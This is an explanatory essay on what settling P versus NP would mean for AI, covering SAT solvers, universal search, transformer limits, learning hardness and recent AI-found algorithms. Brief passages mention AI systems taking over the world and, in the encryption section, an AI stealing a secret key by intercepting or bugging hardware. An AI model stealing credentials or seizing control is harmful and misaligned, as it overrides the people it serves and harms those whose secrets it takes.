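Nobody has an equivalent test for whether a program will do what people want. In his December post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow wrote that P = NP would speed up progress on problems such as curing diseases "without the angst of LLMs that might rise up against us". A SAT algorithm would have no aims of its own, but people would use it to find other programs. The smallest program that matches an expert's decisions on the training examples might behave very differently in new situations. The solver could rule out any harmful behaviour that someone had defined precisely enough for a computer to check,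 but only in the situations the definition covered.

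## Would a proof that P equals NP provide such an algorithm?

A proof that P equals NP would not necessarily provide such an algorithm. If the proof included an algorithm that took n² steps, people could start on the tasks in the previous section once someone had programmed it. But the algorithm might take n^100 steps, or the proof might show that a polynomial-time algorithm exists without identifying it. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, told Basu and Sabin that a proof of P = NP would make almost all cryptography "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice".

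### Proofs that exhibit no algorithm

Knuth's example of algorithms that exist although nobody can write them down is Robertson and Seymour's graph algorithms, which come from a theorem about forbidden patterns. Suppose you want to build a network out of string so that no closed loop in it forms a knot. If a network allows this, it still does after you remove a link, or shrink a link until its two ends meet. Robertson and Seymour proved that every property that survives such changes has a finite list of forbidden patterns, and that a network has the property exactly when it contains none of them. A program can check for each pattern in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time test for the property exists. But the theorem does not supply the list. When it showed that a fast test for the knot property exists, nobody knew even a slow one.

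A proof of P = NP could similarly leave people knowing that a fast program for 3-SAT exists but not which one it is. Leonid Levin found a way to use such a program without identifying it.

### Levin's universal search

Levin's 1973 paper on NP-completeness, *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, also contains a theorem that for any problem whose solutions a program can check quickly, some algorithm is as fast as any other, apart from a constant multiplier and a polynomial amount of extra work. *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011) recounts that Levin gave no hint of the proof, and that the mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot thought readers had missed the theorem in their excitement over the rest of the paper.

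For a satisfiable formula, the algorithm works as follows:

1. List every possible program, in a language where no program is the beginning of another.
2. Run them all at once on the formula, giving a program of L bits a fixed share of 1/2^L of the computer's time. The rule about beginnings keeps the total of the shares at or below 1.
3. Whenever a program outputs a setting of the variables, check whether it satisfies the formula.
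4. Stop at the first setting that does.

Suppose that P = NP and that some 1,000-bit program finds satisfying settings in n³ steps. The search works even if nobody knows which program this is. It gives the program 1/2^1000 of its running time, so it finds a solution within about 2^1000 × n³ steps. The multiplier is enormous but does not grow with n, so the search runs in polynomial time. Chen and Flum prove in *On Optimal Inverters* that P = NP if and only if a search of this kind solves all satisfiable formulas in polynomial time. So if P = NP, people already have a polynomial-time method for finding solutions.

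The method is useless because the search would take about 2^1000, or 10^301, steps to reach the first step of a program 1,000 bits long. A thousand bits is only 125 characters, or about two lines of code. A machine that performed 10^18 steps a second would need about 10^283 seconds to get that far, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. On formulas with fewer than about 1,000 variables, the search would end before it reached the clever program. A program that just prints one particular setting of the variables needs only slightly more bits than there are variables, so one that prints a correct setting would succeed first. The search would then be a slow form of exhaustive search.

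Sharing the time differently among the programs does not help. Chen and Flum describe a schedule that adds a new program each round and runs every active program for one step. If the jth program on the list needs t steps, the search takes up to about (t + j)² steps. A 1,000-bit program is roughly number 2^1000 on the list, so the search would take impossibly long even if t were small.

Levin's search never stops on an unsatisfiable formula, because no program can output a satisfying setting. If we knew that the search solves every satisfiable formula within, say, 2^1000 × n³ steps, we could stop it at that point and answer no. We could not do this with a proof that gave no bound on the running time.

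Gasarch's *If P=NP Then There Is a Program For SAT* describes a program that always stops. Given a formula of length n, it takes the first few programs on a list, each with its own polynomial time limit, and tests them on every very short formula. It then runs the first one that passes on the given formula. If that program outputs a setting of the variables, Gasarch's program checks it. If it outputs "no", Gasarch's program accepts that without a check. Both the number of candidates and the length of the test formulas grow like log log n, so every faulty program ahead of the first correct one eventually fails a test. If P = NP, Gasarch's program therefore runs in polynomial time and makes only finitely many mistakes. Each mistake is to reject a satisfiable formula, although Gasarch's slides state the reverse.

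For a formula of a million symbols, Gasarch's program would consider five candidates and test them on formulas of up to five symbols. It would reach candidate number 2^1000 only on formulas of about 2^(2^(2^1000)) symbols. Gasarch calls the program "completely impractical". He gives a similar program for factoring that never makes a mistake, because it can recognise primes directly and check any factor it finds. If factoring is in P, this program already breaks RSA encryption in polynomial time, but it is too slow to be a threat.

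A proof that gave no algorithm would thus be a theorem about programs that people can already write but have no reason to run. It might still encourage many more people to look for a better algorithm.

### Polynomial algorithms that nobody runs

Even an explicit algorithm could be too slow to be useful. The table shows how long algorithms with various running times would take on an input of length 1,000, at a billion steps a second.

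| Steps | For n = 1,000 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| n³ | 10^9 | 1 second |
| n⁴ | 10^12 | 17 minutes |
| n⁶ | 10^18 | 32 years |
| n^12 | 10^36 | 3 × 10^19 years |
| n^100 | 10^300 | 3 × 10^283 years |

A polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to use. With 1,000 variables, an algorithm that takes n^12 steps would need 32 billion years on a computer that runs 10^18 steps per second. At a billion steps per second, an n^100 algorithm would take 40 trillion years on an input of length 2. With 1,000 variables, it would take 10^300 steps, which is hardly better than exhaustive search, which tries about 10^301 settings.

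The exponent 12 comes from the polynomial-time test for primes that Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published in 2002. The test needs no randomness or unproved assumptions, and they first proved that it takes at most about n^12 steps for a number of n bits. The discovery was a landmark, but programmers who need large primes use other tests. The most common one makes random choices and has a chance of error that programmers can make as small as they like.

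Other algorithms have small exponents but are too complicated or have huge constants. In 1991 Bernard Chazelle showed how to cut any polygon into triangles in time proportional to its number of corners, but the method is so intricate that programmers use slightly slower ones. The fastest multiplication method of 2019 uses a Fourier transform in 1,729 dimensions and would be faster in practice only for unimaginably long numbers. The general method for finding one of Robertson and Seymour's patterns takes about n² steps, times a constant that depends on the pattern. For a pattern of just four points, the constant is larger than a tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below.

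### Whether a slow first algorithm would improve

The first algorithm for a problem is rarely the best, and an impractical one can lead to a practical one. Linear programming is the most encouraging case. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan showed that it is in P by giving a method whose running time grows as n⁶, where n is the number of variables. Engineers kept using the older simplex method, which isn't guaranteed to run in polynomial time but was much faster in practice. Five years later, Narendra Karmarkar found a method that lowered the exponent to 3.5. For 1,000 variables, n³·⁵ is about 30 million times smaller than n⁶. Descendants of Karmarkar's method are now standard tools.

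A large exponent may also reflect a weak proof rather than a slow algorithm. In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved a polynomial bound on the simplex method's running time for inputs with small random changes, which explained why the method is usually fast. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025) reports that the bound included a term raised to the power of 30, and that other researchers spent two decades lowering it. The method was already fast in practice. If someone proved that an algorithm solves 3-SAT in at most n^30 steps, it would be worth running the algorithm to see how long it really takes.

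By 2005, Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance had lowered the exponent for prime testing from 12 to about 6. Gary Miller had designed a test in 1976 that takes about n⁴ steps, but its correctness depended on the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Claude proved that hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions in November 2026, which showed that Miller's test always works and so lowered the exponent to about 4 without a new algorithm. In the table's terms, the guaranteed time for a 1,000-bit number fell from 32 years to 17 minutes.

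OpenAI's October matrix multiplication method, by contrast, was a new algorithm. It lowered the exponent by about 0.12, after human researchers had spent more than three decades lowering it by a few thousandths. This suggests that AI could shorten the time between a first algorithm for 3-SAT and a much better one, perhaps from years to weeks. Solvers are also well suited to automated improvement, because an AI agent can change the code, run it on thousands of formulas and keep the changes that make it faster. SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* lists separate categories for solvers that AI has written or tuned, and these solvers are not eligible for the regular prizes.

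But not every large exponent can be reduced. The time hierarchy theorem implies that some problems in P need at least n^100 steps, and no known result rules out a large exponent for 3-SAT if P = NP. OpenAI's model soon proved that 2.25 is the limit for matrix multiplication, so faster research can also reveal sooner that no improvement is possible. A lower exponent does not guarantee a usable method either. Programmers do use Strassen's matrix method of the 1960s, but the record-breaking methods of the following decades had constants too large for practical use. The famous successes also started from exponents such as 6, 12 and 30, so they are weak evidence of what would happen to an algorithm that took n^1000 steps.

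### What SAT solvers already do

A new algorithm would have to compete with the SAT solvers that engineers use to check chip designs and software. Most of the best solvers are based on conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), as Hirsch (2026) explains in *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning*. The solver guesses the value of one variable, then looks for clauses in which every term but one is now false. The remaining term must be true, so the solver can set its variable without guessing, which often determines the values of other variables. When every term in some clause is false, the solver traces the conflict back to the guesses that caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination.

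Suppose a formula contains the clauses (not a or not e or f) and (not a or not e or not f), and the solver has guessed that a, b, c and d are true. If it now guesses that e is true, the first clause makes f true and the second makes it false. The values of b, c and d play no part in this conflict. The solver therefore adds the clause (not a or not e), undoes its guesses about b, c, d and e, keeps a true, and sets e to false. A search that only reversed its latest guess could run into the same conflict for all eight settings of b, c and d. With 20 irrelevant variables, it could do so about a million times.

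Formulas from industry often have many such conflicts that involve only a few variables, so each new clause can rule out a large part of the search. The 2025 SAT Competition used 400 formulas, many of them new. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning sequential solver settled 327 of them (82%) within 5,000 seconds each, and the winning parallel solver settled 337 within 1,000 seconds each. In the main track, a solver that declares a formula unsatisfiable must also produce a proof that a separate program can check.

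The 2026 results show that extra hardware helps little with the formulas that remain. According to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by SAtRes, the research group behind the parallel solver Mallob, the best sequential solver settled 276 formulas with a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula. Mallob settled 300 on 32 processor cores with a limit of 1,000 seconds. On 800 cores with a limit of 200 seconds, it had five times as much computing available per formula as on 32 cores, but settled only one more.

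A formula's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. Iser and Schreiber (2026), in *Application Highlights*, compare two formulas from the 2023 competition that each encode whether two circuits can ever give different outputs. One has 260,000 variables, and a solver found a difference in 1.33 seconds. The other has only 4,000 variables, but its circuits always agree, and no sequential solver could prove this in 5,000 seconds.

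Clause learning alone provably takes exponential time on some formulas. The best-known example states that 21 pigeons fit into 20 holes with no two sharing a hole. People can see at once that this is impossible by counting. A CDCL solver instead derives each new clause by combining existing ones using a rule called resolution, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of any resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with the number of holes. Solvers can avoid this problem by treating the pigeons as interchangeable and considering only one of many equivalent arrangements. The sequential and parallel winners of 2026 both used Satsuma, a tool that detects such symmetries. Improvements like this keep raising the standard that a new algorithm must meet. Armin Biere, a leading solver developer, ran competition winners from 1992 to 2023 on the same hardware to rebut the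 claim that there had been no major breakthrough in almost two decades.

The next table compares solvers' performance on the two circuit formulas with that of algorithms that take exactly the stated number of steps for n variables and run at a billion steps a second.

| Method | 4,000 variables | 260,000 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential solvers in 2023 | more than 5,000 seconds | 1.33 seconds |
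| n² steps | 0.02 seconds | 68 seconds |
| n³ steps | 64 seconds | 7 months |
| n⁴ steps | 3 days | 145,000 years |
| n^12 steps | 5 × 10^26 years | 3 × 10^48 years |

Even an n² algorithm would be slower than the solver on the larger formula. On the smaller one, an algorithm would need an exponent below about 3.5 to finish within 5,000 seconds. It could still be useful without replacing CDCL, because engineers could run both methods side by side and stop when either finished, which would at most double the work.

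Fortnow predicts that no version of the October algorithm for 3-SAT will ever beat CDCL. He also asks what P = NP would let people do, apart from breaking codes, that they cannot already do. One answer is proving that two complicated circuits always agree, because a solver can fail at this even when the circuits are small.

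## What would a proof that P does not equal NP change for AI?

A proof that P ≠ NP would show that every polynomial-time program, including any polynomial-time AI system, fails on some 3-SAT formulas. Most computer scientists already assume this, and no current AI system depends on P = NP.

### What a transformer could not do

Most language models are transformers, neural networks that read a text and output one token at a time. A reasoning model outputs many intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and each token can depend on all the earlier ones. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much these steps add to what a transformer can compute. They studied an idealised transformer whose weights stay the same for every input length n.

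| Reasoning steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰, which circuits with a fixed number of layers and majority-vote gates can solve |
| About log n | At most the problems in L, which need memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can compute in one pass, and perhaps more |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

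The last row follows from two simulations. A transformer can carry out one step of a Turing machine with each token, and an ordinary program can reproduce t steps of a transformer in roughly t² + n² steps. The first simulation assumes a slightly unusual transformer design, but the second, which sets the upper limit, also covers standard designs.

If P ≠ NP, no such transformer can solve every 3-SAT formula in polynomially many reasoning steps. Letting it run a polynomial-time SAT solver would not help, because the two together are still a polynomial-time program. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that a transformer with an unlimited chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, so in principle it could solve any formula by trying every setting of the variables. For 50 variables, that would take at least 2^50 tokens, or about 360,000 years at 100 tokens a second.

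AI companies also build larger networks over time, which a proof about programs might not cover. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that transformers designed separately for each input length can simulate any circuit with T gates in T reasoning steps. If 3-SAT had polynomial-size circuits, a series of growing networks could solve it even though P ≠ NP, provided someone found the right weights for each length. Only a proof that 3-SAT has no polynomial-size circuits would rule this out.

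Neither kind of proof would make any existing system worse at the formulas it already solves. A model that reads at most a million tokens has finitely many possible inputs, and P ≠ NP implies nothing about a finite set. In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Lance Fortnow recalls a cartoon from a 1979 textbook in which an employee who can't find a fast algorithm tells the boss that a long line of famous people can't either. The lesson used to be to give up on an NP-complete problem, but Fortnow now calls NP-completeness "a starting point to try other approaches", because good tools exist for many practical cases.

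AI systems could still find hard proofs if P ≠ NP, which rules out only a polynomial-time method that finds a short proof whenever one exists. An AI system could even prove P ≠ NP without contradiction, because it would have found a single proof, which would show that no system can quickly find every short proof.

### Training a three-node network

Training a neural network is a search problem, and it is hard even for tiny networks. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest (1988) studied a network of three threshold nodes. Each node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Two of the nodes read the n inputs, and the third combines their outputs.

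Suppose a three-node network should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, x and y, is 1. The first node can test whether x + y is at least 1, the second whether x + y is at least 2, and the third whether the first output minus the second is at least 1. These weights are easy to find, but the problem becomes harder as the number of inputs grows. Blum and Rivest proved that deciding whether any weights and thresholds make the network match a given list of examples is NP-complete. A proof of P ≠ NP would therefore show that no polynomial-time algorithm can always train this network perfectly.

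Engineers train networks with billions of weights anyway, partly because a larger network can be easier to fit. Suppose, for instance, that a designer can add one node for every example whose answer is 1. The node gives weight 1 to each input that is 1 in that example and weight −1 to each input that is 0. Its threshold is the number of 1s, so only that example reaches it. A final node outputs 1 if any of the others does. With m examples, this takes at most m + 1 nodes and no search.

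Such a network only memorises its examples, but designers can choose any size between three nodes and m + 1. Blum and Rivest concluded that it is important to choose a network and an input encoding that suit the problem. They left open whether the result extends to nodes with smooth outputs, which gradient descent needs. For some smooth functions, the fitting problem turned out to be trivial.

Training also doesn't have to be perfect. A network that misclassifies 1% of its examples may be very useful, but it would not solve Blum and Rivest's problem. Hardness proofs of this kind also use examples that encode another NP-complete problem, whereas nobody designed photographs or sentences to be hard to fit.

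### The claim that learning human cognition is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) go much further in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, where they claim to prove that building human-like AI by machine learning is intractable. They conclude that any AI system made in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that only looks like a mind.

The argument concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. Each data point pairs a situation, written in n bits, with something a person might do in it. Dr. Ingenia must find a program of limited length that picks human-like behaviour more often than random guessing would, by a margin of at least 1/n^d for some fixed d. If half of all behaviours counted as human-like, n were 1,000 and d were 1, a success rate of 50.1% would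 be enough. The learning method is even allowed to fail to find such a program most of the time.

van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast method for this task would also solve a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, every example is a string of bits with a yes-or-no label, and one of two things is true:

- Some short, fast program predicts every label correctly.
- No short program predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin toss.

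To find out which case holds, one would give the examples to Dr. Ingenia's method and test the resulting program on new examples. If the program beat a coin toss, the first case would hold. But Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work on learning short programs implies that the two cases are hard to tell apart, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP. A proof of P ≠ NP strong enough to rule out such algorithms would make the formal theorem's conclusion unconditional.

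A proof that P does not equal NP would not make the conclusion about AI more certain, because the theorem is about a different problem. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the theorem's proof needs a method that works for every source of examples that a fast program can generate. Human behaviour is only one such source, and it is highly structured; someone's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A method could learn human behaviour and still fail on the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance.

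Guerzhoy tests the argument by replacing human behaviour with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the argument would also prove that a computer can't learn to classify those photographs, although computers have done so since 2012. It would even prove that a computer can't learn to tell whether a picture is brighter than average grey. He compares the mistake to calling a particular formula hard because SAT is NP-complete, when the formula might be an easy 2-SAT instance.

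The best defence of the original argument is that people are unusually general. Van Rooij and colleagues note that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation, so the things people do would include computing very hard functions. Guerzhoy answers that the data could then include the written steps, which might make learning easier. If the data left out those steps, the examples could include messages encrypted with a secret key, but an AI system that failed to predict those messages would be no less human-like.

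There is also evidence that current systems do meet Dr. Ingenia's low standard. If only one word in a vocabulary of 50,000 is the right next word, random guessing finds it 0.002% of the time, and language models do far better than that on human writing. This does not refute a theorem about what happens as n grows, but it suggests that the theorem's hard cases are not typical of human behaviour.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from evolution. If a physical process on Earth produced people who use language, and producing them is intractable when P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. There is a third possibility, since a task that needs exponentially growing amounts of computation can still be done once, and evolution had billions of years. But the argument does show that no complexity theorem can rule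 out producing human-level intelligence.

### Hard problems and the power of AI

Some writers use complexity to argue that AI will never be much more capable than people, because both face the same hard problems. In the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern lays out the steps this argument needs:

1. Most tasks that call for intelligence are NP-hard or harder.
2. Such tasks can be solved only when they are small.
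3. The most capable agent can therefore handle only slightly larger cases than its rivals.
4. Slightly larger cases bring only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

Gwern rejects nearly all of them. In response to the first, Gwern notes that the hardness results concern exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, but researchers have found the shortest tour of 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest. People can also change the task, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor so that robots don't have to recognise their surroundings.

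The essay responds to the later steps by arguing that small advantages can have large effects. Based on their chess ratings, a leading 2016 program would win about 94% of games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and 99.8% of five-game matches. The essay also quotes Scott Aaronson, who makes a similar point that robots could take over the world without solving every NP problem quickly, if their imperfect methods were better than people's.

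Gwern's argument is supported by the failure of past predictions based on complexity. The science writer Ramez Naam cited protein folding as a problem that grows exponentially harder, but the AI system AlphaFold 2 later predicted the shapes of most natural proteins well. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, suggested that people who work on computationally hard mathematics would never run out of work. Gwern replied that chess and Go are hard in the same sense, and AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis.

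However, each step may still hold for the tasks that matter most, even if it can fail for others. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Complexity no bar to AI* objected that complexity is still a decent guide to real difficulty, especially when it is measured for approximate answers on typical inputs. Sorting a list is easy and simulating quantum mechanics is hard, as the theory suggests.

Approximation does not always avoid the difficulty either. Aaronson calls the approximation thresholds an electric fence, and a proof of P ≠ NP would make them firm limits. Gwern's appeal to faster hardware is also weak wherever the work actually doubles with each added variable.

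Encryption is the clearest case in which greater intelligence might not help. Trying every 128-bit key at 10^18 keys a second would take about 10 trillion years, and a machine a million times faster would still need 10 million years. If there is no shortcut, an AI system would be as unable as a person to compute the key. It could still steal the key, and the essay lists ways the US National Security Agency has got round encryption, such as intercepting computers in the post and planting bugs in them. So a hard problem can block one route to a goal while leaving others open. However, P ≠ NP alone would not show that encryption is secure.

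### Five possible worlds

P ≠ NP concerns the hardest inputs, but encryption has to be hard to break nearly every time. Impagliazzo described five possible worlds that differ in how hard problems are to solve. He illustrates them with a teacher, Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Gauss with a problem that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse must be able to show the class the answer afterwards.

| World | What is true there | How Grouse fares |
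|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or fast randomised algorithms solve every problem in NP | Gauss solves everything |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard on some inputs but easy on typical ones | Finding a problem that takes Gauss a day might take Grouse a week |
| Pessiland | NP problems are hard on typical inputs, but there are no one-way functions | Gauss is stuck, but so is Grouse |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but strangers can't agree on a secret in public | Grouse wins |
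| Cryptomania | Strangers can agree on a secret in public | Grouse and a favourite pupil agree on a problem aloud, and only they can solve it |

A one-way function f is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. Grouse can use such a function by picking x, computing y = f(x), and asking Gauss to find an input that gives y. One-way functions, like the scramblers in Gowers's argument, can't exist if P = NP (Kabanets and Andrews, 2011, *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds*). Nobody knows how to prove that they exist if P ≠ NP.

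A proof of P ≠ NP would leave the last four worlds possible. It might not rule out all of Algorithmica, because a randomised algorithm could still solve NP problems quickly. A lower bound for circuits would rule out such an algorithm, since any fast randomised algorithm can be converted into small circuits.

Heuristica would resemble a world in which P = NP, except that the time needed to solve a problem could depend on how long it took to think of it. Suppose each solution leads to a new problem, and solving a problem takes twice as long as all the work that led to it. If the first problem takes one second to think up, the second is reached after three seconds, the third after nine, and the twenty-first after 3^20 seconds, or about 110 years. An AI system working through a long chain of research questions could slow down like this, even though each question was easy compared with the effort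 behind it.

Pessiland is the most surprising of the five for machine learning. Impagliazzo calls it the worst of all possible worlds, because it has neither fast general solvers nor cryptography. Computational Complexity's *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004) explains that people in Pessiland can create hard problems but, unlike people in Minicrypt, cannot create hard problems whose solutions they know. Yet Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin showed that if every function is easy to invert on typical inputs, a general method can learn the behaviour of an unknown program from examples in polynomial time on average. The examples can come from any source that a fast program can imitate. A near-universal learning method could therefore exist even if P ≠ NP.

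### Rules that no learner can find

No such method exists in Minicrypt or Cryptomania. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed why in 1989 using public-key encryption, which lets anyone encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key decrypt it.

In a toy version of the RSA system, the public key consists of 33 and 3, and encrypting a number means cubing it and taking the remainder after division by 33. The messages 2, 5, 7 and 4 become 8, 26, 13 and 31. Suppose a learner has to predict from the encrypted number whether the message was odd. Its examples are 8 (even), 26 (odd), 13 (odd) and 31 (even). The secret key is 7, and a simple rule that uses it is right every time: the message was odd if the encrypted number, raised to the 7th power and divided by 33, leaves an odd remainder.

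A learner that found such a rule for numbers hundreds of digits long, or even predicted somewhat better than chance, would break the encryption. Being given examples would not help an attacker, because anyone with the public key can make as many as they like. So if RSA is secure, no fast method can learn this rule from examples, even though a small circuit can compute it.

Kearns and Valiant then adapted the encryption so that much simpler devices could decrypt it, including neural networks with a fixed number of layers of threshold nodes. Their result also holds whatever form the learner's answer takes, so unlike the limit that Blum and Rivest found, it can't be avoided by training a larger network.

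Learning circuits in general is hard under a weaker assumption, that one-way functions exist. If they do, so do pseudorandom functions, which no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random functions. An efficient learner that could predict pseudorandom functions would be able to distinguish them, so no such learner can exist. The existence of one-way functions therefore matters more to the theory of learning than P ≠ NP does. This limit may matter little for practical machine learning, because cryptographers design pseudorandom functions to have no pattern a learner can use, and there is no sign that language or vision works like that.

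### What the proof's methods could add

A proof that P does not equal NP could be more useful than its conclusion, for example by helping with derandomisation, which means replacing a program's random choices with computed ones. Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson found a way to do this using a hard problem. If small circuits can't predict the problem's answers, any fast program can use those answers instead of coin tosses and behave almost as it would with real coin tosses.

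Impagliazzo describes how hard problems can be used to remove randomness from algorithms, with results that depend on how hard the problems are. If some problem solvable in 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c, needs circuits of exponential size, every fast randomised algorithm has a polynomial-time version without randomness. If the circuits only have to outgrow every polynomial, that version may take up to 2^(n^ε) steps, for any ε above 0. Nisan and Wigderson needed problems that are hard on typical inputs, but later work showed that worst-case hardness is enough.

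A proof that 3-SAT has no polynomial-size circuits would give the weaker benefit but could not give the stronger one, because 3-SAT is not hard enough. A formula that uses n variables is at least n log₂ n bits long, so the number of steps in even an exhaustive search grows less than exponentially with the formula's length. A proof of P ≠ NP that gave lower bounds only for programs, and not for circuits, would bring neither benefit by this route.

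AI developers would gain little from derandomisation. Training uses random numbers to set the initial weights and shuffle the data, but a deterministic program usually generates them already. The theorem would help explain why such programs work, but it would not make training faster.

A natural proof could offer much more, because it contains a fast test that many truth tables pass but those of small circuits never do. In 2016 Marco Carmosino, Russell Impagliazzo, Valentine Kabanets and Antonina Kolokolova, who also co-wrote the paper about Dr. Ingenia, proved that a test of this kind can be turned into a learning algorithm. Suppose an unknown function f has a small circuit, and the learner may ask for f's value on any input:

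1. The learner uses Nisan and Wigderson's method on f, as if f were a hard problem, to generate long strings of bits.
2. Because f has a small circuit, each string is the truth table of a small circuit, so it fails the test.
3. Many random strings pass, so the test can tell the generated strings from random ones.
4. Nisan and Wigderson had shown how to turn any such test into a circuit that predicts f slightly better than chance. By first encoding f with extra redundancy, the learner can make the prediction right on nearly all inputs.

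The theorem has already led to one new algorithm. Researchers had natural proofs for circuits with a fixed number of layers whose gates can also count modulo a prime number, such as 3. Carmosino and colleagues used these proofs to build an algorithm that learns any function with a small circuit of this type in slightly more than polynomial time.

A natural proof that 3-SAT has no polynomial-size circuits would also give a learning algorithm for circuits in general. The algorithm could take up to 2^(n^ε) steps, so it might not be practical. It would also need to choose which inputs to query, and it would be accurate only on random inputs. But such a proof is unlikely, because most cryptographers believe that strong pseudorandom functions exist, and the natural proofs barrier rules out such a proof if they do. A proof by diagonalisation, like the ones for VP ≠ VNP, would probably not give a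 learning algorithm in this way.

A proof by Ryan Williams's method would also provide a faster satisfiability algorithm for general circuits, since the method needs one. That algorithm might be no more usable than the 3-SAT algorithms from October.

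## How would either result affect the pace of AI progress?

A proof that settled P versus NP could accompany faster AI progress for two reasons. It could cause the progress by giving AI developers an algorithm they can use, or it could be a sign of progress, because an AI system that can settle the question can probably do other hard research too. If an AI system proved P ≠ NP, the proof would be almost entirely a sign of progress rather than a cause. A usable algorithm for NP problems would speed up AI research no matter who found it, but if a mathematician found it without AI, the discovery would reveal nothing about what AI systems can do.

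If a proof of P = NP gave no usable algorithm, its main effect would probably be to make companies search hard for a faster one. Some of the researchers and chips for that search would come from other AI projects, so AI progress could slow down at first. Developers' plans already assume P ≠ NP, so a proof of it would not change them unless the methods in the proof turned out to be useful.

### Theoretical breakthroughs and small improvements

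Several algorithms from 2026 speed up basic computing operations, so they show how a breakthrough in theory affects AI in practice. The most relevant operation is matrix multiplication, which takes up most of a transformer's computing time. After OpenAI lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication to 9/4 in October, other researchers quickly made the method more concrete. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) mentions a constructive proof by Rafael Pass, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) writes out an algorithm.

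Maier nevertheless expects no change in practical computing, because the exponent describes how the number of arithmetic operations grows, not how long a chip takes. AI chips contain circuits built to run the schoolbook method on small blocks of numbers. A method with fewer multiplications can still lose time moving intermediate results in and out of memory. Its extra additions and subtractions can also magnify rounding errors, which matters when a model stores its numbers in 8 or 16 bits.

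OpenAI's November theorem that no exponent below 9/4 is possible doesn't slow AI progress either. It implies that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 4,096, a realistic size in a language model, that minimum is 67 million. The schoolbook method uses 69 billion, so the theorem doesn't rule out a method that uses a thousand times fewer.

The Fourier transform results have even less to do with language models, which rarely use the operation. The standard method takes about N log N steps to transform N numbers. Aaronson gives OpenAI's October improvement as roughly N (log N)^0.9999999999999 steps. If the constant factors are equal, that saves about one step in three trillion when N is a million. The November method takes about N √log N steps. On the same assumption, the standard method would take about 4.5 times as many steps for a million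 numbers, but the November bound allows for an extra factor that could cancel the gain at any realistic size.

The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts (2026) reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI also found a new algorithm for linear programming in November. The number of arithmetic steps the algorithm takes does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. Programmers have little to gain from this because they usually fix the number of digits in advance. Developers also train neural networks by gradient descent instead of linear programming.

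No company has publicly reported using any of these algorithms to train or run a model. That is weak evidence that companies won't use them soon, because the algorithms are all only a few weeks or months old. The constants and the design of the chips are better reasons not to expect it.

AI systems have sped up AI training by making small improvements to existing software. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests every version automatically and builds on the best ones. In 2025 it sped up a kernel, a short program that chips run constantly during training. Google Cloud reports that the kernel ran 23% faster and that this cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a way to schedule tasks that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

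A large speedup in one part of training can be a small speedup overall, as in the Gemini figures. A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that shortened the whole training run by 1%, the kernel accounted for only about 5% of the run, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved at most that 5%.

Some later figures are much larger. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), summarised by the programming site daily.dev, describes a further year of use. AlphaEvolve improved circuit designs for Google's next AI chips, and the payments company Klarna used it to double a transformer's training speed. Klarna probably had more room for improvement than Google, whose engineers had been tuning Gemini for years. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a similar system at Meta. Its kernels ran 1.2 to 17 times as fast as the standard PyTorch versions, and it cut kernel development time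 from weeks to hours.

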